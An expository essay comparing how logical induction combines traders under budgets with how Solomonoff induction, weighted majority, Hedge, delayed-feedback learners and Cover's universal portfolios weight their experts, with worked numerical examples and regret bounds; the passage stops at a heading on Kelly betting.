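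Continuity also protects the forecasts when outcomes depend on them. The statistician Philip Dawid described a sequence in which an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50 per cent. Vovk and colleagues show that defensive forecasts for this sequence approach 50 per cent, where a continuous betting rule can't treat forecasts just below 50 very differently from those just above. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors. If each day has a new sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents, the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents.

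*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) extends the method to experts whose advice depends on the forecast, much as traders' orders depend on the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention defensive forecasting in their review of related work, but cite a 2012 learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that also uses market prices as predictions. A trader in logical induction may hold shares in sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes, so its worth depends on which plausible world one considers. Their construction has to deal with this difficulty, which does not arise in the game between Forecaster and Skeptic, where every round ends with a known outcome and Skeptic's capital is always a definite number.

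## Mixing predictors by Bayes' rule, as Solomonoff induction does

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by averaging the forecasts of every possible program, giving shorter programs larger weights. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this method, *Solomonoff induction*, as the one to compare with their own. Both methods combine an infinite list of candidates by giving each a positive starting weight. But Solomonoff induction mixes forecasts instead of bets, so a small starting weight does far less harm.

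### How Bayes' rule moves the weights

A *predictor* assigns a probability to each possible next item of a sequence, given any beginning. Its probability for a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for the successive items. A *Bayesian mixture* assigns each predictor on a list a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture's probability for a sequence is the weighted sum of the predictors' probabilities.

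After each item, Bayes' rule multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability the predictor gave that item, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The mixture's forecast for the next item is the average of the predictors' forecasts under the new weights.

Suppose predictor A always gives a 90 per cent probability that the next bit is 1, predictor B always gives 50 per cent, and their starting weights are 25 and 75 per cent. The mixture's first forecast is 60 per cent. If the first two bits are 1s, A's weight rises to 37.5 per cent and then to 52 per cent. If the third bit is a 0, A's weight falls to 18 per cent.

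### What a small weight costs

The standard score for such forecasts is *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability p to what happened has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 bits at 100 per cent, 1 bit at 50 per cent and 2 bits at 25 per cent. Its total loss on a sequence is log₂(1/P), where P is the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

The guarantee follows from one inequality, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses to prove it in a single line. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

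mixture's probability ≥ weight × predictor's probability

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most log₂(1/weight) bits. For a predictor with weight 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the difference is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. The bound holds for every sequence, whatever process generated it.

For example, suppose a predictor with weight 2⁻²⁰ gets every bit right with certainty, and the rest of the weight belongs to a predictor that always says 50 per cent:

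| Bits seen | Weight of the perfect predictor | Mixture's probability for the correct next bit | Mixture's loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a million | 50% | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 10 bits |
| 20 | 50% | 75% | 19 bits |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.95% | just under 20 bits |

The inequality resembles the dominance inequality for the combined trader, but a trader's winnings do not increase its weight in the combined trader, although other schemes do reinvest them. A copy with weight 2⁻²⁰ can win about $3.1 million from the market before it reaches the limit on its gains. In the Bayesian mixture, the perfect predictor's weight doubles relative to its rival's with every bit, so the two weights are equal after only 20 bits.

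### Solomonoff's bound on total error

Solomonoff gave each predictor a weight that depends on κ, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If a predictor's weight is at least 2^(−κ), the mixture's loss exceeds that predictor's loss by at most κ bits. This also limits how far the mixture's probabilities can be from the true ones.

Suppose a random process generates the bits, and a program of κ bits can simulate it. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. On average, this squared error is at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, times the extra log loss expected at that step. Adding up over all steps gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

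total expected squared error ≤ 0.35 × κ

For a 20-bit program, the total over an infinite sequence is at most about 6.9. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* explains that if the total is at most C, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than ε is at most C/ε². So the expected number of times the mixture is off by more than 10 percentage points is at most about 693 over the whole sequence.

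These bounds hold for the exact mixture. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study predictors that only approximate it, as a neural network trained on many kinds of data might. They measure closeness by the predictor's total extra log loss, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture. If this is η bits, the error on a process with weight w can grow by an amount on the order of η/w. For η = 0.001 and w = 2⁻²⁰, their upper limit on the total squared error rises from 6.9 to about 586.

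Their proof that such errors can occur starts with a sequence whose beginning has a probability of about one in a million under the mixture. After that beginning, the approximate predictor gives each of the next 1,048 bits a 50 per cent chance of being 1. It matches the mixture everywhere else. Because the beginning is so rare, the extra error averaged over all processes according to their weights is only of order η. But on a process that always produces this sequence, all 1,048 forecasts are useless. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) finds a similar penalty when the predictor faces an environment that responds to actions.

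MarketMaker's approximation carries the same risk, since its total tolerance of $1 allows a copy with weight 2⁻²⁰ to gain about $1 million.

### Listing every semimeasure

Solomonoff wanted the mixture to include every computable predictor, but any program that lists them all also lists programs that never finish. Time limits would solve this, as they do for traders, if any late forecast were replaced with 50 per cent. The mixture would then be computable, but it would include only the predictors that meet the limits.

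No computable mixture can cover all computable predictors. For any computable predictor, a program can always choose a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50 per cent. That predictor then loses at least one bit at every step, while a second predictor that runs the program loses nothing. Sterkenburg traces this argument, which resembles the one against a computable neutral measure, to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that the second predictor needs only about as much computing time as the first.

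Levin solved this by enlarging the class until a program could list it. A *semimeasure* gives each finite string of bits a number between 0 and 1. The numbers for a string's two one-bit continuations (010 and 011 for the string 01) add up to at most the number for the string itself, whereas in an ordinary probability distribution they add up to exactly that number. Any shortfall is the probability that no further bit ever appears, which allows for programs that get stuck.

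Levin's class contains every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. For each string, the program produces fractions that rise towards the right number, but it need not indicate how close they are. A universal mixture of these semimeasures takes three steps:

1. List all programs and run them side by side, treating their outputs as proposed numbers for strings. Ignore any proposal that is lower than an earlier one for the same string.
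2. Start every string at zero and raise its number towards the latest proposal. Cut back any rise that would take the total for the empty string above 1, or the total for two continuations above the number for the string they continue.
3. Multiply each resulting semimeasure by a positive weight and add them up.

Suppose the number for the string 01 has reached 0.6 and the numbers for its two continuations have reached 0.3 and 0.2. A program now outputs 0.5 and 0.3 for the continuations. Adopting these values would raise the continuations' numbers by 0.3 in total, but they can rise by only 0.1 before their sum reaches 0.6. Each rise is therefore cut to a third, giving about 0.37 and 0.23. If the number for 01 later reaches 0.8, both continuations can rise to the program's values.

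Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The complexity of finite objects*, use a proportional cut of this kind to keep approximations consistent. They build their universal semimeasure by feeding random bits to a universal program, without writing out a sum. The first bits select a program and the rest serve as its input, so a program with a 20-bit code is selected with probability 2⁻²⁰. Selecting programs at random has the same effect as weighting them. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) writes out the weighted sum and requires only that the weights are positive, add up to at most 1 and can be approximated from below.

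### Cutting back compared with budgeting

Levin's cut and Budgeter solve the same kind of problem. No program can tell in general whether another program's numbers will always form a semimeasure, or whether a trader's losses will stay within a limit. Both constructions therefore accept every candidate and enforce the limit as they go:

| | Cutting back a semimeasure | Budgeter |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Continuations add up to no more than the string | Losses of at most b dollars in every plausible world |
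| Room left | The string's number minus those of its continuations | b plus the worth of the trader's holdings |
| Size of the cut | Room left ÷ proposed rise | Room left ÷ possible loss, in the world where this is smallest |
| Candidate that respects the limit | Reaches its own numbers in the end | Makes exactly its own trades |
| After a cut | Can catch up if more room appears | Never trades again |

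Levin's cut has to be reversible because a program may produce valid numbers but output those for a string's continuations before those for the string itself. Budgeter can stop a trader permanently because trades happen in a fixed order, so a trader that appears to have overspent has in fact done so.

Every semimeasure also has a total probability of at most 1, so the mixture needs only one copy of each. Traders have no such common limit, so the combined trader needs a copy of each one for every budget.

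Programs that never finish are less of a problem for Levin's sum than for a market. If a program stops producing output, its numbers stay where they are, and the sum can still rise as other programs raise theirs. A market requires a complete strategy every day, so programs must run under time limits.

Because of this tolerance, no program can compute the forecasts. The universal mixture is itself a semimeasure in Levin's class, because rising approximations to its parts add up to a rising approximation to the whole. But a forecast for the next bit is the ratio of two of the mixture's values. The approximations to both values keep rising, so their ratio can move either way, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can even approximate the forecast from below. In logical induction, by contrast, the combined trader falls outside the class of efficient traders, but a program can compute the market's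 prices.

### Knowing everything or knowing one thing

Each component of a Bayesian mixture has to give a probability for every bit, including bits it has no information about. Suppose predictors A and B start with equal weights. A predicts every even-numbered bit correctly with certainty and gives 50 per cent for the odd-numbered ones, while B does the reverse.

The mixture gives the correct first bit a probability of 75 per cent. B's weight then rises to 2/3, just before the bit that only A can predict, so the mixture gives the correct second bit a probability of 67 per cent. The weights then become equal again, and the cycle repeats forever. The mixture has a log loss of one bit on every pair, although A and B together predict the whole sequence correctly. It can do better only if the list also contains a third predictor that predicts both bits of each pair.

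Traders don't have to bet on everything. One trader can buy shares only in correct forecasts of even-numbered bits, and another only in correct forecasts of odd-numbered bits. If nobody bets against them, the prices of both kinds of shares rise towards $1, even though neither trader predicts the whole sequence.

Traders can also see the current prices, so some need no knowledge of the subject. For example, the trader that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ" profits whatever φ means. Garrabrant and colleagues call this principle "Keep the experts small" and describe it as a key difference from methods inspired by Solomonoff. Each trader corrects one kind of mistake in the prices, and the market combines the corrections.

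A Bayesian mixture has particular difficulty when it is part of the world it predicts, because its list must then include a description of a world that contains the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for agents that predict their own actions and one another's. Its solution relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A market can price sentences about its own prices without such a device because its traders' orders vary continuously with those prices.

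### Moving weights and lost budgets

Bayes' rule removes bad predictors gradually. Before rescaling, each bit of log loss halves a predictor's weight. Similarly, each dollar a trader loses halves the total weight of its surviving copies.

Predictor A's weight fell from 52 to 18 per cent after a single 0, but under Bayes' rule a few more 1s would restore it. A trader in logical induction can't regain lost copies. If it falls $3 behind in some plausible world and later wins $100, its copies with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 are still gone. The remaining copies keep their original weights, which add up to only an eighth of the original total. That sum depends on the trader's worst loss so far, not its present worth.

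### A preference for simplicity that traders enforce

The universal mixture favours simple explanations because it gives them more weight. In a market, each trader's weight in the combined trader depends only on its budget and its position in a list, which can be in any order. Every logical inductor still gives simple sentences some protection, because certain traders divide their money among sentences according to how simple they are.

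Garrabrant and colleagues call this the *Occam bound*, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. It comes from the traders described earlier, which spend at most 2^(−κ) dollars on each sentence, where κ is now the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. These traders prevent the price of a sentence that is never refuted from settling below a fixed constant times 2^(−κ). This minimum is 1,024 times as high for a sentence whose shortest program is ten bits shorter. Applying the bound to a sentence's negation gives a matching upper limit, below $1, on where the price of any unprovable sentence can settle.

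A second result connects the market directly to Solomonoff induction. If the language is extended with an infinite sequence of new symbols, each standing for a bit about which the axioms imply nothing, the market can price sentences such as "the sequence begins with 01101". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of every such sentence is at least a fixed positive constant times the value the universal semimeasure assigns to the corresponding string.

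The proof uses another series of traders, each of which spends at most $1. Trader k buys a sentence about a beginning when its price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the number the semimeasure assigns to that beginning. The trader can't compute this number, so it uses a rising approximation that it can compute in polynomial time. Trader 9, for example, pays less than a twentieth of the number, so each dollar it spends buys shares with an average payout of more than $20, where the average weights sequences by the semimeasure. If prices stay too low, it keeps buying until the combined average payout of its shares reaches $10.

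The payoff on at least one sequence must be at least the average, and every sequence is plausible because the axioms imply nothing about the bits. In that sequence's world, trader 9 is at least $9 ahead. If no positive constant worked, each trader k would at some point be at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world, which the Parametric Traders lemma rules out.

The reverse is false. If the market's limiting prices are multiplied by any fixed positive constant, however small, some of them still exceed the universal semimeasure's corresponding values. To show this, Garrabrant and colleagues assign one bit to each program. The bit must be 0 if the program stops and prints 0, must be 1 if it stops and prints 1, and can be either otherwise. No program can compute a sequence that meets these conditions.

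A program can still list the conditions as it finds programs that stop, and the conditions are consistent with one another. The market's limiting prices therefore give a positive probability to all of them being true, whereas the universal semimeasure gives this a probability of zero. If that probability were positive, a program could compute a sequence that meets every condition, which no program can do. It would start from a suitable beginning and choose each bit by a weighted majority of the likely continuations.

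In both methods, the preference for simplicity is weaker than it may seem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the universal machine, and so the lengths of all programs, changes Solomonoff's bound only by a constant. But Sterkenburg points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large if the machine is chosen after seeing the sequence. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's guarantees come from giving every candidate a positive weight, and doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything. The proof that no efficient trader can exploit the market likewise depends on positive weights and not on the order of the list.

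## Reweighting experts by their losses: weighted majority and Hedge

Bayes' rule works for experts that state probabilities, but many experts only answer yes or no, or recommend an action. Weighted majority and Hedge, two algorithms from online learning theory, reweight experts of this kind. A small prior weight is again much less of a handicap for an expert than for a trader. However, both algorithms require that no expert loses more than a fixed amount in one round, and traders don't meet that condition.

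### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, combine experts that each predict 0 or 1. With a penalty of 1/2, each round has three steps:

1. Add up the weights of the experts that predict 0, and of those that predict 1.
2. Predict whichever answer has the larger total.
3. If that prediction is wrong, halve the weight of every expert that made it. Otherwise leave the weights alone.

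Suppose experts A, B and C have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A predicts 1 and the others predict 0, so the algorithm predicts 1. If the answer is 0, A's weight falls to 0.3, and B and C together can outvote it in the next round.

To bound the number of mistakes, start with prior weights that add up to 1. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the experts that were wrong hold at least half the total weight. They lose half of what they hold, so the total falls to 3/4 of its previous value or less. After M mistakes it is at most (3/4)ᴹ. An expert with prior weight w that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least w × 2⁻ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms gives

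M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂(1/w))

If an expert with weight 2⁻²⁰ makes 10 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 72. Halving the expert's weight adds only 2.41 mistakes to this limit, whereas halving a trader's weight doubles the limit on its gains.

A gentler penalty makes the mistake bound depend less on the expert's mistakes and more on its prior weight. If the algorithm multiplies weights by 0.9 instead of 1/2, each of the expert's mistakes adds 2.05 to the bound instead of 2.41, but each halving of the prior weight adds 13.5. No deterministic algorithm can get the amount added per expert mistake below 2. Suppose one expert always says 0, another always says 1, and the right answer is always the opposite of the algorithm's. The algorithm is then wrong every time, while one of the experts is wrong at most half the time. Choosing answers at random avoids this problem. *Optimal Prediction Using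 Expert Advice* (2023) proves that, up to negligible terms, the best randomized learner can expect half as many mistakes as the best deterministic bound allows.

### Hedge

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, divides its stake among the experts instead of taking one side:

1. Give each expert a share of the stake in proportion to its weight.
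2. Observe each expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1, and take the average of these losses, weighted by the shares, as the learner's loss.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the *learning rate* η (eta) sets how strongly the algorithm reacts.

For yes-or-no questions, the learner can pick an expert at random, using the shares as probabilities, and follow that expert's answer. The learner's loss is then its chance of making a mistake.

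The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of a chosen expert. An expert with prior weight w and total loss K ends with weight w × e^(−ηK), so the total weight is at least that large. In each round, the total weight is multiplied by the average of e^(−η × loss). By a standard inequality of Wassily Hoeffding, this average is at most e^(−η × average loss + η²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1. If the learner's total loss after T rounds is L, the total weight is therefore at most e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Comparing the two limits gives

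regret = L − K ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8

The best learning rate makes the two terms equal, which gives a bound of √(T ln(1/w)/2). For an expert with weight 2⁻²⁰ over 10,000 rounds, the best rate is about 0.105 and the regret is at most about 263, or 2.6 per cent of the rounds. With a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, the regret is at most about 372.

Freund and Schapire's own bound is looser in this case, at about 540, but it improves if the expert's loss is known in advance to be small. For an expert that makes at most 10 mistakes, it limits the regret to about 31, so Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most about 41, compared with 72 for weighted majority.

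Under log loss, the same prior weight adds at most 20 bits to the loss, however long the sequence is. Hedge's bound grows with the square root of T, and Freund and Schapire point out that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in general.

### An infinite list of experts

Neither proof limits the number of experts. The prior weights only have to be positive and add up to 1, such as 1/(i(i+1)) for the expert at position i. But no program can consult infinitely many experts in a round, so Littlestone and Warmuth give a version that consults a finite pool from the start of the list. After each mistake, it extends the pool until the experts outside it have too little weight to affect the vote much. New experts enter with their full prior weight, regardless of any mistakes they would have made earlier.

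This adds only 1 to log₂(1/w), which raises the limit in the earlier example from 72 mistakes to 74. The pool may become very large, however, if the prior weights fall slowly:

| Prior weight of expert i | Pool after 50 mistakes | Most mistakes if expert 1,000 makes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i(i+1)) | about 3.1 billion experts | 74 |
| 2⁻ⁱ | 32 experts | 2,435 |

Steeper weights do little harm if later experts make more mistakes anyway. Littlestone and Warmuth describe running one learning algorithm with its parameter set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where doubling the parameter doubles the limit on the algorithm's mistakes. If log₂(1/w) also doubles from one setting to the next, the steep weights raise the final bound only by a constant factor.

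### Tuning without knowing the future

Hedge's best learning rate depends on the number of rounds and on the prior weight of the expert that turns out best, and the learner usually knows neither.

If the number of rounds is unknown, the learner can work in blocks of 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, restarting in each block with a suitable learning rate. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, use this method to show that a program can learn from an infinite list of experts. In block k, their learner gives equal weights to the first k experts. Its regret in that block is at most √(2ᵏ ln(k)/2), so the average regret against any expert approaches zero. (The paper's printed formula swaps the number of experts and the number of rounds, but the conclusion still holds.) The method adds new experts slowly, with the twentieth included only after more than a million rounds.

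A single learning rate also can't be best for every expert on an infinite list. Over 10,000 rounds, a rate of 0.105 gives the lowest regret bound for an expert with weight 2⁻²⁰. For an expert with weight 2⁻²⁰⁰, the same rate gives a bound of about 1,450, while the best rate for that expert gives 833.

*Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) handles both unknowns with a different algorithm. It adds a penalty for low prior weight to each expert's past loss, subtracts a random amount, and follows the expert with the lowest result. It doesn't need to know T, and its expected regret is at most √T × (ln(1/w) + 2). To bring the logarithm under the square root, Hutter and Poland group experts with similar weights, run the algorithm within each group, and run it again to choose among the groups. Over 10,000 rounds, grouping lowers the bound for a weight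 of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from about 7,130 to 3,470, but raises it for a weight of 2⁻²⁰ from about 1,590 to 1,880.

Experts can also enter late. Entering at round 500 adds 500 to an expert's bound, apart from a term that is the same for all experts, because the loss per round is at most 1. A late start likewise sets a trader back by only a fixed amount.

Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, remove the learning rate. Their formula for scoring experts in effect averages over all possible learning rates, much as the combined trader includes a copy of each trader with every budget. Their regret bound depends on how much the experts' results differ from the learner's, so rounds in which all experts do equally well add nothing to it. But the bound also includes a start-up term that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts, so it doesn't cover an infinite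 list. Freund and colleagues note that a similar algorithm, published by Luo at about the same time, avoids this term.

### What the fixed loss range does

Hedge needs no budgets because its losses are bounded and a bad expert's weight falls as it loses, which together limit the damage it can do. Suppose a perfect expert has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, and an expert that loses 1 in every round has the remaining weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bad expert's weight falls by about 10 per cent per round relative to the perfect expert's. Their weights are about equal after 139 rounds. Even if the bad expert keeps losing forever, the learner's total loss never exceeds about 139, which acts as an implicit budget for the bad expert.

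This protection fails if losses can grow, because Hedge changes the weights only after a loss. An expert might be perfect for 1,000 rounds, collect nearly all the weight and then lose $1 million in one round, and Hedge would lose most of the million too. Budgeter avoids this by cutting orders before the trade.

If losses can be as high as 100, the bound of 263 becomes 26,300. If the stakes double every round, no algorithm can keep regret small relative to the total stakes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two experts loses 2ᵗ dollars in round t. Any learner expects to lose half of the total stakes. The luckier expert loses only about a quarter on average, because it avoids the loss in the last round, which accounts for about half of the total. The learner's expected regret is therefore about a quarter of the total stakes, however many rounds there are.

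*When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) allows occasional huge losses, assuming only a limit on the average squared loss. Earlier algorithms that adapt to an unknown loss range have regret bounds that include the largest single loss, which researchers had treated as a minor term. Suppose 100 experts each face 10,000 rounds, and each loss has a one-in-a-million chance of being 1,000 and is otherwise zero. The average squared loss is then 1, but the largest loss is at least 500 on average, while the main term is about 215. Moulin and colleagues remove the largest-loss term from the bound by shrinking or ignoring exceptionally large losses when they update the weights.

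Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, weaken the assumption further. They assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + ε is bounded, for some ε between 0 and 1, and find that the best possible regret grows as T^(1/(1+ε)), which is √T if ε is 1 and T^(2/3) if ε is 1/2. Their algorithm achieves this rate without being given ε or the bound. But both papers assume a finite number of experts, and a trader that doubles its stakes every day would exceed any such bound on its average loss.

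### When answers arrive late

In Hedge, the losses are known at the end of every round, but a market may have to wait indefinitely for a proof. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that long delays can have the same effect as growing stakes.

In their example, a forecaster predicts one fair coin toss once, the next toss 10 times, the next 100 times and so on. It learns the result of each toss only after making all its predictions about that toss. The correct forecast is always 50 per cent, which has a squared error of 0.25. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty has a squared error of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails.

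After four tosses and 1,111 predictions, the correct forecaster's total loss is about 278. The gambler's total is at most 111 if the fourth toss is heads, even if all the earlier tosses were tails, and at least 1,000 if it is tails. The latest toss always accounts for about 90 per cent of the predictions, so one lucky result makes up for all earlier losses. If a second gambler always forecasts tails, one of the two gamblers is well ahead of the correct forecaster after every toss, so no forecaster's average regret against both can approach zero. Hedge would keep moving its weight to whichever gambler had just won.

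A falling learning rate can make these tosses count about equally, but it would fail again with longer runs of predictions. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can adapt its learning rate to unbounded delays if it knows how long each answer took. The rate still has to allow for outstanding answers, which can be about 90 per cent of all answers in the coin example.

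Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor solve this with an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the answer to the previous comparison has arrived, so each toss counts at most once. EvOp adds a small handicap for forecasters further down its infinite list and follows the one whose worst comparison is best. If some forecaster on the list gives exactly the right probabilities for part of the sequence, EvOp's forecasts for that part approach them. EvOp has no guarantee if the best forecaster is good but not exactly right.

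EvOp can also be extremely slow. If the answer to day n's question arrives on day n², the comparisons might fall on days 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion.

In a market, budgets would eliminate the gamblers. Suppose the gambler who favours heads buys one share at 50 cents for every prediction. By its last prediction about the fourth toss, it has staked $500 on that toss, and its earlier winnings are at most $55.50. A copy with a budget of $100 therefore runs out of money before anyone learns the result. Copies with larger budgets last for a few more tosses, but they all run out eventually.

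### Experts that abstain

The forecasters in EvOp's list may decline to answer some questions, and online learning researchers call such experts *specialists*. Hedge can include them by averaging only over the experts that answer and assigning the learner's own loss for that round to each expert that doesn't. This leaves the average loss unchanged, so the proof still works. It also means that the regret bound compares the learner with a specialist only on the rounds in which the specialist answers.

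This solves the earlier problem of predictors A and B, which can each predict only half the bits of a sequence. If each abstains on the bits it can't predict, the mixture follows A on the even-numbered bits and B on the odd-numbered ones, and predicts the whole sequence correctly.

A trader can likewise abstain by placing no order. But some traders, such as the one that compares φ with "not not φ", have no forecast of their own, so they could not take part as specialists.

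### Why Hedge does not replace the combined trader

One could try using Hedge to set the traders' weights in the combined trader. The traders' strategies depend on the day's prices, which are not yet set, but Hedge could weight the strategies by their past results, and MarketMaker could then find those prices.

Those past results are harder to define, because Hedge needs one loss for each expert, but a trader's worth differs from one plausible world to another. A trader that has bought a share of an undecided sentence at 50 cents on each of 99 days is $49.50 ahead in some worlds and $49.50 behind in others. With a learning rate of 0.1, Hedge would give it about 20,000 times as much weight in the first group of worlds as in the second. Using the worst world would penalize traders for buying theorems before they are proved, while using the best would reward them for buying falsehoods that nobody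 has refuted yet. Using different weights in different worlds would produce several combined orders, but the market can set only one price. Fixed weights avoid the problem because the same weighted sum gives the combined trader's worth in every world.

Hedge's guarantee would be too weak even if the deductive process settled every bet by the next day. Suppose a trader with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ gains $1 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and never loses. It exploits the market, but by day 10,000 it is only $4 ahead, while Hedge's bound allows a regret of hundreds of dollars. The allowed regret grows much faster than the trader's gains, so the bound can't show that the mixture profits. With a fixed weight, each $1 gain adds about a ten-thousandth of a cent to the combined trader's worth, and the total of these additions grows without limit. The budgets ensure that the other traders can never reduce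 the combined trader's worth by more than $2.

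## Letting wealth set the weights: universal portfolios and Kelly betting

Bayes' rule and Hedge recalculate the weights after every result. If the candidates bet their own money, no separate formula is needed, because those that win have more to bet next time. A logical inductor keeps its weights fixed, but some of its traders reinvest their winnings, and a small weight delays these traders far less than it delays traders that always bet the same amount.

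### Spreading money over every portfolio

A *constant rebalanced portfolio* keeps a fixed proportion of its money in each asset. Price changes upset the proportions, so the investor has to trade every day to restore them. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1991) describes a strategy that divides the starting money evenly among all such portfolios, lets each one grow separately, and holds their combined assets.

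Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, give an example with two assets that never get anywhere: cash, and a stock that rises by some factor one day and falls back the next. Suppose the stock doubles and halves. Each portfolio starts with $1:

| | All cash | 25% stock | 50% stock | 75% stock | All stock | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (doubles) | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $1.75 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
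| Day 2 (halves) | $1.00 | $1.09 | $1.13 | $1.09 | $1.00 | $1.08 |
| Day 3 (doubles) | $1.00 | $1.37 | $1.69 | $1.91 | $2.00 | $1.63 |
| Day 4 (halves) | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.27 | $1.20 | $1.00 | $1.18 |

The half-and-half portfolio alternately gains 50 per cent and loses 25 per cent, as *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) also illustrates. It grows by 12.5 per cent every two days because it sells stock after each rise and buys after each fall. After 100 days, a dollar has grown to about $361 in the half-and-half portfolio and about $135 in the universal portfolio, but has gained nothing in either asset alone.

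The investor can combine all the portfolios in one account. Its stock share is the average of the individual portfolios' stock shares, weighted by each portfolio's current wealth. By day 2 the portfolios with more stock have grown more, so the average has risen from 50 to 55.6 per cent. *Universal portfolios in stochastic portfolio theory* (2015) describes this as Bayesian updating, with the starting wealth as the prior and the current wealth as the posterior.

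### The guarantee against the best fixed portfolio

Cover and Ordentlich compare the universal portfolio with the best constant rebalanced portfolio, which an investor could identify only after seeing all n days of prices. For two assets and any sequence of prices, the best portfolio ends with at most n + 1 times as much money as the universal one. This bound falls to 2√(n + 1) if the starting money is divided according to the Dirichlet(1/2) distribution, which puts more of it into portfolios that are nearly all cash or nearly all stock.

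For 1,000 days, these factors are 1,001 and about 63. They reduce growth by about 0.7 and 0.4 percentage points a day, and this reduction approaches zero as n increases. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a slightly tighter factor of √(π(n + 1)), which is about 56 for 1,000 days. The actual shortfall can be much smaller. In the example above, evenly spread weights guarantee only $3.57 after 100 days, but the universal portfolio earns $135.

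The factor n + 1 comes from dividing each portfolio's money into imaginary piles, one for each possible sequence of daily choices between all cash and all stock. If a portfolio keeps a share s in stock, then over two days the pile that is in stock on day 1 and in cash on day 2 starts with a fraction s(1 − s) of the portfolio's money. Over n days, a pile that spends r days in stock starts with a fraction sʳ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Together, the piles earn exactly what the portfolio earns.

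Let C be the number of n-day sequences with r days in stock. A constant rebalanced portfolio puts the same amount into each of these C piles, so each pile starts with at most 1/C of the portfolio's money. The universal portfolio's share in each pile is the average of sʳ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʳ over all values of s, the fraction in stock, from 0 to 1, which is 1/((n + 1)C). Each of its piles therefore starts at least 1/(n + 1) times as large as the matching pile in the best constant rebalanced portfolio. Matching piles grow by the same factor, so the universal portfolio's final wealth is also at least 1/(n + 1) times that of the best portfolio.

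Each additional asset multiplies the first factor by n + 1 and the second by √(n + 1). It also makes the calculation harder. Cover and Ordentlich's exact method stores n + 1 numbers for two assets and on the order of nᵐ⁻¹ for m assets, or about 10²⁷ for ten assets over 1,000 days. *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios* presents a faster implementation.

Cover tested the method on 22 years of prices for two stocks, Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, which rose by factors of 8.9 and 4.1. The best fixed portfolio, with 55 per cent in Iroquois, grew by a factor of 73.6, and the universal portfolio grew by a factor of 38.7. But Cover chose these stocks because they were volatile, and the calculation ignores trading costs. With IBM and Coca-Cola, whose prices moved together, the universal portfolio barely beat the individual stocks.

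The same approach works for any list of investment strategies. Cover and Ordentlich give each of m experts 1/m of the money, so the total is always at least 1/m of what the best expert would have had by starting with all of it. For an infinite list, the shares can shrink as long as they add up to 1. The investor's money then grows by at least w times the growth factor of any expert with share w. The combined trader has a similar guarantee, but its inequality subtracts $2 for the other traders' losses. The investor's guarantee doesn't need this subtraction, because the investor pays in all the money at the start and no account can fall below zero.

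*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) uses this to combine universal portfolios that start in different rounds. The total is at least as large as any one of its parts, including the one that started at the best time. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) applies universal portfolios to statistical tests in which evidence against a hypothesis builds up like a gambler's wealth.

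### Kelly bettors

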